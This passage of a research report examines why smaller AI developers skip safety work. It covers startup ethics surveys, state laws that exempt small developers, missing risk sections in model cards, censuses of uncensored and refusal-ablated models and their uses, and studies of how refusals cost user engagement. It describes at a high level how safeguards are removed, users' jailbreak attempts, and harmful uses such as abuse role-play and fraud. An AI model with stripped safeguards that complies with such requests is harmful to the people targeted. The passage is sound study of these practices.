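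Partners mattered more. Startups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have ethics principles, 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them and 15 points more likely to have dropped data. Startups with experience of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, were also more likely to have principles and to have dropped data. Bessen and colleagues make no causal claim. The technology firms may have taught startups to take ethics seriously, or they may have preferred to share data with startups that already did. Either way, a valuable partner that cares about ethics raises b in the decision rule by giving the startup a reason to pay for ethics work.

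These results are only weak evidence against a simple shortage of cash, because just 6% of the firms that received the survey answered, and those that did may have been prouder of their ethics than the rest. Size also mattered somewhat, with three quarters of firms with more than 50 employees having principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. (Both shares are above the overall 58%, so they presumably come from a subset of the firms.) Larger startups were also much more likely to have dropped data or dismissed someone, though very small firms have fewer people to dismiss.

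*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a follow-up with 376 responses, found that startups that took costly steps, such as dropping data or turning down business, were more likely to raise venture capital later. It found no such link for written policies. Investors may reward these costly steps, or well-run startups may be more likely both to take them and to raise money. Impink also stresses that startups lack the legal teams, training and spare resources of larger firms, so the same step can be harder for them.

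In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people involved in AI development in 43 countries. People at mid-sized companies and in government described more robust ethical frameworks than people in smaller or less structured organisations. The paper also summarises earlier studies in which developers complained of limited resources, a lack of practical tools and too little support from their organisations, which are mostly forms of inability. But the same body of research also found misaligned incentives, and companies that gave ethics a lower priority when it conflicted with efficiency or business goals, which sounds more like unwillingness.

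### Laws that exempt small developers

Several American states have written into law the assumption that smaller developers can't afford as much safety work. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its heavier requirements apply only to those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. These large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies currently qualify.

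Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). It goes further than California and New York by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act measures size differently. In the version that the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes, a large developer is one that has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. That version also counts a cheaper model as a frontier model if the developer made it by distillation (training it on a stronger model's outputs) and spent more than $5 million on computing. The Act could therefore cover some distilled models, but only if their developer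 also passes the $100 million test.

The EU's AI Act is less generous. Small firms have to comply with it, but they get simplified paperwork and lower maximum fines.

The American thresholds exclude almost every developer this report calls smaller. *SB 53 FAQs*, which seems to describe an earlier draft of the California bill, puts the cost of a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, far more than an early-stage startup could afford. The draft also barred the state's attorney general from extending the definition to developers that had fewer resources or were significantly behind the frontier. The exemption doesn't prove that these developers couldn't have complied, because legislators were considering risk as well as cost and presumably expected weaker models to do less harm.

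Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. Z.ai has a market value of about $65 billion but would count as small in California and Illinois. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, it will pass the $500 million threshold in 2028. Until then, it has no legal reason under these laws to publish a risk framework or pay for an audit. An exemption saves a developer money, but it also removes one incentive to do safety work, the threat of a fine.

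Some advocates for startups dislike thresholds that exempt smaller developers. Jung and Lindfors argue that legislators add them when they know an obligation is too heavy for small companies, and that the obligation then applies to a startup as it grows. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that carve-outs create a "regulatory cliff" for developers of open models that cross the threshold.

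The lobby's figures show that startups are poor, but they are little evidence of what safety work costs. Besides the $655,000 budget, Jung and Lindfors cite $4 million for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and more than $10,000 for a single advanced chip, which are costs of building AI. They give no cost for safety work, only the length of the US government's voluntary guide to AI risks, which runs to nearly 50 pages with a playbook of more than 200. They want a shorter version, which is sensible and would cost little to produce. Many of the startups they describe also have little need for expensive safety work, such as hiring virologists. One makes a wristwatch that detects falls, and another monitors beehives.

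Estimates of the cost of regulation are not much better. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy. But it calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and instead tries asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours required.

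Critics reply that the industry has an obvious interest in making safety rules sound expensive. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, and that the technology lobby campaigned fiercely against the Illinois law. AI Frontiers argues against restricting open models, but it calls outside testing and documentation before release "relatively straightforward" and notes that large technology firms objected even to reporting their red-teaming results.

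These critics are mostly talking about rich companies, so their reply does not refute a startup that really has only $655,000 and says it cannot afford safety work. The prices of that work are better evidence than anyone's complaints, and they suggest that such a startup cannot afford uplift trials but can afford basic refusal training.

### Cheap work that is missing too

Most developers on Hugging Face don't write even a few sentences about a model's risks in its model card, the page that describes the model to people who might download it. Doing so would cost almost nothing, so cost is probably not the main reason safety work is missing.

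*RiskRAG* (2025) counted about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,000 of them, about 14%, had a section on risks, and only 2,672 of those sections were unique, so most must have been copies. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined the unique sections. About 37% of the risks they listed concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, but nearly all of these were about models lacking some capability or robustness. Such warnings are useful, but they don't tell anyone whether a model will help to build a weapon.

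A newer count had a similar result. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 98,000 models for the information that belongs in an AI bill of materials, a standard list of what went into a model. It found a safety risk assessment for 9.8% of them. This figure is probably too low, because the software used for the count must have missed some of what developers wrote. It found no stated intended use for any model, although *What's documented in AI* (2024) had already analysed many sections on intended uses in a study of 32,000 model cards.

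Safety reporting looks better in smaller samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found some kind of safety evaluation in about 65%, though it was often superficial. Cards that researchers select for study are probably better than the typical upload. The full site contains student projects, test files and narrow classifiers, many of which have no risks worth describing, so the 86% figure exaggerates the problem. The share of capable chat models without a risk section would be more useful, but these counts don't separate out those models.

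Even so, thousands of developers have evidently left out something that costs no money. The best defence of the affordability argument is that a small team is short of attention as well as cash. Writing about risks is harder than it looks. *What's documented in AI* reports that, in Hugging Face's own research, users had the most trouble with the sections on limitations and uses. Developers in the *RiskRAG* study said they usually concentrated on the technical parts of a card and overlooked the risks. When the researchers showed them descriptions of relevant risks, they said they felt enlightened and inspired. This suggests that some of them had not thought about risks, rather than having decided not to write about them, although they may have responded warmly out of politeness.

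Staff attention also matters for safety work that involves training the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of adding a method to an existing training process as part of the safety tax, alongside any loss of performance, and argues that developers are more likely to use methods that are easy to add. A nine-dollar training run may still take an engineer several days to set up and check, which is a substantial part of a three-person team's week.

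But developers do find time for other parts of the card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* found that 73% of model cards included a licence, 39% included the names of training datasets and 25% included technical settings from training, compared with the 9.8% that included a safety risk assessment. The licence comparison is a little unfair because choosing a licence takes seconds. Listing datasets and settings takes more effort, and developers still did it two and a half to four times as often as they included a risk assessment. They probably expect users to ask about the data rather than the risks.

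A developer that has the hour needed to write a risk section but spends it on something else is able to do the work, and would be more likely to do it if it took less time. Money would not help much unless it paid for someone to write the section. A tool that drafts the section might help, if the developer uses it.

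## Demand for models that do not refuse

Some developers may leave out safety work because their users don't want it. On this argument, many people look for models that refuse less, and some developers respond by choosing to leave refusals out. Such users raise r in the decision rule, where r is what a developer loses by adding a safeguard. This may put the developer in the position of C.

User demand could explain why smaller developers skip refusal training much better than it could explain why they skip other safety work. Users notice when a model refuses a request, but few would notice whether its developer had tested it for dangerous capabilities or published a risk policy.

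Permissive models clearly have users, but it is harder to show how many, whether they chose the models for their permissiveness, and whether their choices affect the companies that train models or only the hobbyists who modify them.

### Three counts of uncensored models

Three studies have searched Hugging Face for uncensored models, and their totals are 8,608, 11,598 and 3,471. The totals differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

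In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched names, tags and model cards for 18 terms, including "uncensored" and "roleplay". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. It misses models whose makers describe them in other words, and it probably includes role-play models whose refusals nobody had removed.

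In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,104 candidate models and recorded which model each one came from and which data its maker had used. They then trained a classifier on models already known to be censored or uncensored. The classifier could recognise an uncensored model even if its card never used the word, for instance from the maker's use of a training dataset with the refusals removed. Using data up to July 2025, it labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. Of these, 8,647 were compressed copies of other models, made to run on cheaper hardware.

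For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, added everything published by 15 prolific accounts, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false positives. It classed 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement.

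| Census | Data up to | Method | Compressed copies | Other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | Not separated | Not separated | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Family links | 8,647 | 2,951 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords and selected accounts, sorted by GPT-5 | 8,164 | 4,018 | 12,182 |

The last row includes 547 merged models, which combine the weights of several others. Without the copies, the two later rows are fairly close, at roughly 3,000 and 4,000 models, but they count slightly different things. 10a Labs counted only models from 2024 onwards whose makers had deliberately weakened their safety behaviour. Lin and colleagues included any model without proper safeguards, even if it had never had any. Their most downloaded entry is the original Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released without moderation.

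Most of the modified models comply with harmful requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts, on subjects such as fraud and disinformation, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier preprint. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time.

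Sokhansanj did not test the original of every modified model, so this was only partly a before-and-after comparison. The original version of one DeepSeek model already complied with 39% of the prompts, and its uncensored version complied with more. Sokhansanj also favoured large and recent models from each family, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of the 8,608 are really uncensored. Lin and colleagues compared altered models with their originals and found that fine-tuning raised the share of harmful prompts answered without a refusal from 21% to 78%, while refusal ablation raised it from 13% to 68%. They tested only 12 altered models for each method and counted any answer without a known refusal phrase as compliance, so some of those answers may have been useless. Still, the two studies got similar results with different prompts and graders.

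### How much demand the counts show

The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time. They had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model.

The 43.1 million downloads are about 2% of the 2.2 billion that *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed across all of Hugging Face. The real share may be smaller, because Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day, while Sokhansanj had only Hugging Face's public totals. But the 2.2 billion also includes image generators, classifiers and other models that aren't used for chat, so the uncensored share of chat model downloads alone would be higher.

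Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who starts a fresh cloud machine every morning may download the same model each time. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is using, so they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Downloads can also undercount users, since a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. And download counts don't show what users asked for, or whether a model with ordinary refusals would have done just as well.

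*Consiglieres in the Shadow* covers 11,598 models, which averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That is four times Sokhansanj's total for only a third more models. Ten models account for nearly half of those downloads, and seven of the ten are Mistral's own releases or members of the older GPT-Neo and GPT-J families. People had many reasons to download these seven, most of them unrelated to refusals.

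The number of uncensored models is an even weaker measure of demand, because it depends on how easy they are to make. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month from January 2024 until November 2025, when new software automated the process, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. User demand is unlikely to have almost quadrupled at the same time. The number has continued to grow. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News, found more than 6,000 refusal-ablated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

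Many of these models probably have almost no users. In the 10a Labs data, 61% of makers had published only one uncensored model. Sokhansanj found that five accounts received 61% of the downloads and 20 received 86%. Compressed copies made up almost half the repositories but only a tenth of the downloads.

People's requests are better evidence of demand. The account that repackages the most uncensored models takes public requests, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Uncensored models make up 80% of what it publishes. Programmers also began building more on these models before the automated software appeared. New applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to easier installation, so it partly reflects convenience too. The 1,643 applications it found had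 about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each.

By contrast, in 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a hosted service that sells access to many developers' models through one account. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter unrepresentative because its users and its selection of models are limited. Uncensored models might also be scarce there because hosting companies are cautious rather than because few customers want them. But if many paying businesses had wanted permissive models, OpenRouter would probably have listed more than one.

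There is demand for uncensored models, and it seems to be growing, though it is probably a small part of total demand. A startup that can't compete with OpenAI for corporate customers might still do well with 2% of a very large market.

### What people want the models for

Some people who want a model that refuses less want it for harmless purposes. A novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer, a security tester may want working attack code, and a nurse may want a direct answer about overdoses. Others have had a harmless request refused. Each would be happy with a model that could identify dangerous requests and refused only those.

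Sex and role-play seem to account for much of the demand. Lin and colleagues searched the models' tags and descriptions for declared uses, and many models had more than one.

| Declared use | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
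| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

These counts are of models rather than conversations, and they include the compressed copies, so a popular role-play model may appear many times. They are also based on the uses that makers advertise, which can differ from actual uses, since a criminal who wants help with fraud can use a model labelled "general".

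The share of uncensored applications built for adult role-play depends on where researchers look. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that ran on uncensored models, and 37 of them offered adult role-play. Two of the seven directories they searched list only adult chatbots, which must have raised that number. On GitHub, only 11 of the 229 applications they found (about 5%) were for adult role-play. 10a Labs found almost the same share there (76 of 1,643), with general chatbots (37%), security tools (16%) and document processing (16%) all more common. GitHub is a site for programmers, and people who want a fictional companion are more likely to use a finished service.

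Some users pay for models that do not refuse. About 71% of the 52 services charged by subscription or by credits. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users on its discussion server and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts there whose owners mentioned paying, which is a minimum count of paying users. The more expensive memberships gave access to more powerful models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, so customers were paying for capability as well as permissiveness.

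The share of demand that counts as harmful depends heavily on how harm is defined. 10a Labs classed 25% of its GitHub applications as explicitly malicious, meaning built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous. In Lin and colleagues' study, two people reviewed 229 applications by hand and judged most to be benign and 14 (6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. Many people would not object to sexual fiction between adults, so neither percentage can be taken as the share of users who mean harm.

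Some uses are indisputably harmful. Lin and colleagues cite reports that Muah.AI hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service prohibited such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users disguised theirs to evade the rule. The same researchers searched 16,106 listings on three criminal forums and found 32 that dealt with uncensored models, mostly advertisements for services built on them. That count is small but may be too low, since sellers have good reason not to name the model they use. NPR also reported a few individual cases, including a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, but called this kind of evidence anecdotal. Nobody can collect much better evidence, because these models run on private computers.

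The evidence for legitimate use is no more systematic, but it includes concrete examples, such as Hugging Face's response to the attack on it. NPR's interviewees mentioned security research, catching criminals, and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Lin and colleagues count 1,390 models made for professional tasks in coding, medicine and security, and suggest that developers altered them because ordinary models are more likely to refuse questions about sensitive knowledge.

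In Sokhansanj's tests, altering models raised compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing message, from almost nothing to more than 75%. Compliance with requests for biased or stereotyped material rose least of any category. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who modify models may care less about biased output and may concentrate on reducing other refusals. That would fit people who mainly want a tool that does what they ask, for good or bad purposes.

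The mix of customers' purposes affects whether a developer counts as unable or unwilling. A developer could satisfy the novelist and the security tester with refusal training precise enough that the model still answers their requests. That takes skill and a lot of testing, and a small developer may find it easier to train hardly any refusals at all. If so, r is high only because the refusals it can produce are crude, and it might accept better ones. But better refusals would more reliably block someone who wants to defraud pensioners, so a developer that wants that customer would not adopt them even if they were free.

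### Who makes them, and why

Among individuals, the most clearly stated motive is a principled objection to refusals. NPR interviewed the author of a popular program for removing them, who compared AI models to search engines and said that criminal use is a consequence of their being tools. He complained that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he said created a stifling intellectual climate. He also argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He was working to keep his program available in case sites such as Hugging Face remove the models people make with it. For someone with these views, b is negative.

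However, he speaks only for himself, and most makers have made no such statement. Many may have removed a model's refusals out of curiosity, or to see whether they could. The high share of makers who published one model and stopped is consistent with that.

Nous Research, which publishes open-weight models, is a more substantial developer. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes its Hermes 4 models as "neutrally-aligned". Nous built the two larger models on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3. To measure refusals, its researchers wrote 166 prompts covering 32 kinds of request that leading models typically turn down, then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

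On this test, which they call RefusalBench, a model scores higher the less it refuses. Refusing earns the points only for three kinds of request: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it did not. GPT-5 scored 11.34. The results table lists the test under "Alignment", next to tests of how well a model follows instructions.

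RefusalBench penalises sensible and excessive refusals alike, though a buyer might want to know about each separately. Its prompts come from categories that leading models refuse, so some of GPT-5's refusals must have been sensible and others excessive. The single total also doesn't show how often Hermes 4 refused in the three categories where Nous wanted it to.

The cost of refusal training cannot explain Nous's choice. Training the largest Hermes 4 took 71,616 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. Wang and colleagues did basic refusal training on much slower chips, and even a thousand times the hours they needed would have been only 8% of the Hermes 4 total. The three exceptions also show that Nous had thought about which refusals it wanted. For most of the 32 categories, at least, Nous's choice is about as clear a case of unwillingness as the public record is likely to contain.

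It is less clear that demand was the reason. Teknium and colleagues complain that other models show "policy rigidity" by breaking off fictional scenes to add disclaimers, and report that Hermes 4 stays in character. They give no figures on what users wanted, so they may have been appealing to people who enjoy role-play or following their own idea of a good model.

The link to demand is more direct for companies that sell permissive models. Venice.ai commissioned one from Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, a family of uncensored models used in 30% of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found. Hartford's model for Venice was based on a Mistral model, and Venice reported that it refused 2.2% of requests. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one made for role-play. It sells these alongside conventional models such as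 GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Another company, Abliteration.ai, markets its models mainly on their lack of refusals. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes it as a startup founded in Palo Alto in 2025 that advertises AI that "doesn't say no" on its website. Around the beginning of September 2026, within weeks of Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, it launched a version of the model without many of the usual safeguards. The company was already offering access to its service in May, according to its page *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026), although some reports treated this launch as the start of the service.

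That page says customers want "fewer hidden provider refusals in valid workflows". In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder makes a similar case for security work, arguing that defenders have to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Customers can add their own restrictions through a separate moderation layer. At launch, though, the company had no robust way to verify who its customers were, so it could not reliably keep attackers out. SC Media also reports that some security companies find the product useful, while others would rather fine-tune a model themselves.

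These businesses show that some people expect to make money from permissive models. These sources include no sales figures from either, and startups often launch products that few people want.

### From people who alter models to companies that train them

Most of this evidence concerns people who modify models, rather than the developers whose motives are in question. A hobbyist who removes the refusals from Qwen is not acting for Alibaba, and the removal is evidence that Alibaba trained the model to refuse, since otherwise there would have been nothing to remove. Four of the five unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test complied with at most 18% of the unsafe prompts. Their developers could also have catered to users who dislike refusals, but evidently did little of this.

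AI companies and the hobbyists who alter existing models serve the same users. Of the 52 web services that Lin and colleagues studied, 71% also offered closed models or ones with safeguards. If a model on such a service refuses to continue a role-play, the customer may be able to switch to another in the settings. The first model's developer then loses that customer's use, whether a large company or a student made the second model. The distinction between the two groups is also less clear for Nous, which alters other companies' models but spends far more on training than any hobbyist could.

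Mistral is an even better example because it trains its own models. The lack of moderation in the first Mistral 7B may not mean much, as it is a base model. But Lin and colleagues also classed two of its chat versions as uncensored, and these had 12 million and 10.5 million downloads. Mistral therefore seems to have released popular chat models with weak safeguards. It is unclear whether it did so to attract users. It might have expected business customers to add their own restrictions, or have had more urgent things to do before the launch.

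If demand were pushing most followers towards permissive models, their own releases should look more like Hermes 4. On Nous's test, most did not:

| Model | Developer | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | Nous Research | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | Alibaba | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 17.67 |
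| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, not reasoning | Alibaba | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 11.34 |

DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below Claude Sonnet 4, and Qwen3 scored above or below Sonnet 4 depending on whether Qwen3 reasoned first. The model that scored closest to Hermes 4 was Grok 4, whose developer has plenty of money. This is one small test from August 2025 by a company with an interest in the result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers behind the frontier were generally giving up refusals to win users.

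Developers may not have needed to release models that don't refuse, because users can make them by altering models that do. Chinese models account for 38% of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs found, and Qwen for 80% of those whose family it could identify. People who alter Alibaba's models in this way are still using Qwen, and Longpre and colleagues note that researchers can reasonably credit a download of an altered model to the developer of the original. A company that mainly wants its models to be widely used therefore loses little by training them to refuse, though one that depends on its own hosted service may lose paying customers to competitors like Venice.

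## What safety costs in users, rankings and performance

Using a safety method can hurt a developer even when the method is free. Users may leave after a refusal, the model may fall in public rankings, and safety training may make it worse at other tasks. These losses are r in the decision rule. A subsidy that pays for the work does not reduce r, so if r is usually large, many developers are in C's position and will decline free safeguards.

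Nearly all the evidence is about refusals, because users rarely notice other safety work.

### Users who stop after a refusal

Comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer is misleading, because the two groups asked for different things. People who type risky prompts may only be testing the model, and many would have stopped after one reply whatever it was. A company could run an experiment by answering some of the requests it normally refuses, but it would then be giving users harmful answers.

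Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chance to get around this. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. One prompt in the data asked for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The same version of GPT-4 received this prompt in ten conversations, refusing nine times and complying once. If chance alone decides which conversations get a refusal, any difference in what users do next is an effect of the refusal.

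The study covers 354,127 conversations with 15 models from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A language model judged whether the first answer in each conversation was a refusal, and the study measured whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev analysed only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because models rarely refuse the rest.

The quantity Kireyev wanted to estimate is

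τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T is 1 if the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. So τ is the average effect of refusals on whether users continue, in the conversations where the model refused. Nobody can observe Y(0) for those conversations, so Kireyev estimated it from similar prompts that the model had answered. In one of the *Encanto* refusals, the user stopped, but the estimated chance that they would have continued after an answer was 29%, so the conversation counts towards a negative effect. Kireyev then used the answered conversations to correct errors in these estimates.

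Adjusting for what users asked makes a large difference for some models. Among users of Koala-13b, an early open chat model, the share who continued was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal than after an answer. Kireyev's adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points.

Some of the 15 models appear in more than one set of conversations, so there are 19 estimates. Thirteen were precise enough for the main results, and they cover 11 of the models.

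| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal on share continuing, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
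| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky prompts | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base model) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

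In the seven estimates at the top, a refusal reduced continued use by 3 to 17 points. The other six are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but not all of them rule out a large loss. The interval for GPT-4o mini on risky prompts includes a loss of 11 points, while the one for GPT-4.1 mini excludes any loss above 0.7 points.

Many GPT-3.5 Turbo users persisted after a refusal, so the model's positive estimate doesn't mean that they enjoyed being refused. About 41% of messages to the model after a refusal were empty, which made it try again and often produce the content it had just refused. Across all 13 estimates, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request and another 20% tried a jailbreak or something similar. Users who continue are therefore often dissatisfied, so the loss of satisfied users is probably larger than the table suggests.

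With some models, a refusal substantially raises the chance that a conversation ends, but most conversations contain no refusal. GPT-4o refused a risky first prompt in 540 of the 14,848 conversations in its general sample, or 3.6%. Each refusal raised the chance of the conversation ending by 7.6 percentage points, so refusals ended about three conversations in every thousand. For GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, in a sample made up only of risky prompts, the same calculation gives about 22 in every thousand. A general-purpose chatbot could easily tolerate losing three conversations per thousand, while a role-play service might have trouble with losing 22.

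These are losses within one conversation. Kireyev did not measure how many people closed their accounts, which matters more to a business. Both collections come from free research sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and the newest model dates from April 2025. When users pay nothing or a flat fee, a shorter conversation even saves the developer some computing.

The method may also miss factors that affect both whether a model refuses and whether the user persists, such as the wording of a jailbreak. For six of the 13 estimates, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. When Kireyev used different software to identify refusals, the effects for the three older GPT-4 versions remained significant, but the one for Vicuna-13b did not. The large effects are therefore more trustworthy than the small ones.

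### How the model words the refusal

Part of the loss may come from the way models refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 prepared responses. Participants saw a neutral request, such as one for classic jokes, with a harmless or harmful reason for making it, and then a response in one of five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance or a full answer.

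Partial compliance means giving general information without details that anyone could act on, and without announcing a refusal. It provoked less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. Participants still liked full answers best, and whether their assigned reason for asking was harmless or harmful made almost no difference to their ratings.

The participants were Americans playing a role in a single exchange. Someone who needed the answer might be less satisfied with a vague one, especially after noticing that information had been left out without notice. Explaining a refusal is more honest and also seems to make users more satisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. However, those refusals were about inability rather than safety, and users were more satisfied even with made-up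 answers than with refusals.

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that they used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. One likely cause is the reward models used in post-training, which score a model's answers so that it learns to produce more of the high-scoring kind. In the researchers' tests, five downloadable reward models, and GPT-4o in the same role, often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. A smaller developer that relies on a free reward model may therefore end up with refusals that annoy users more than necessary. If it then concludes that users won't tolerate refusals, it will look unwilling to do safety work, even though its reward model is part of the problem.

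### From votes to a rank

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a popular public ranking based on users' preferences. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

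Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time. The published scores are those that best fit all the votes. A refusal counts like any other answer, so it lowers a model's score only if the visitor votes for the other model.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 contests, each with one prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest with 88% accuracy. An "ethical" refusal is made for reasons of safety, law or morality, and the category includes a bare "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request". In a "technical" refusal, the model says it lacks the ability or information. A disclaimer is a warning followed by an attempt to answer.

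| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27%, so a model that warns the user and then answers loses fewer votes than one that declines.

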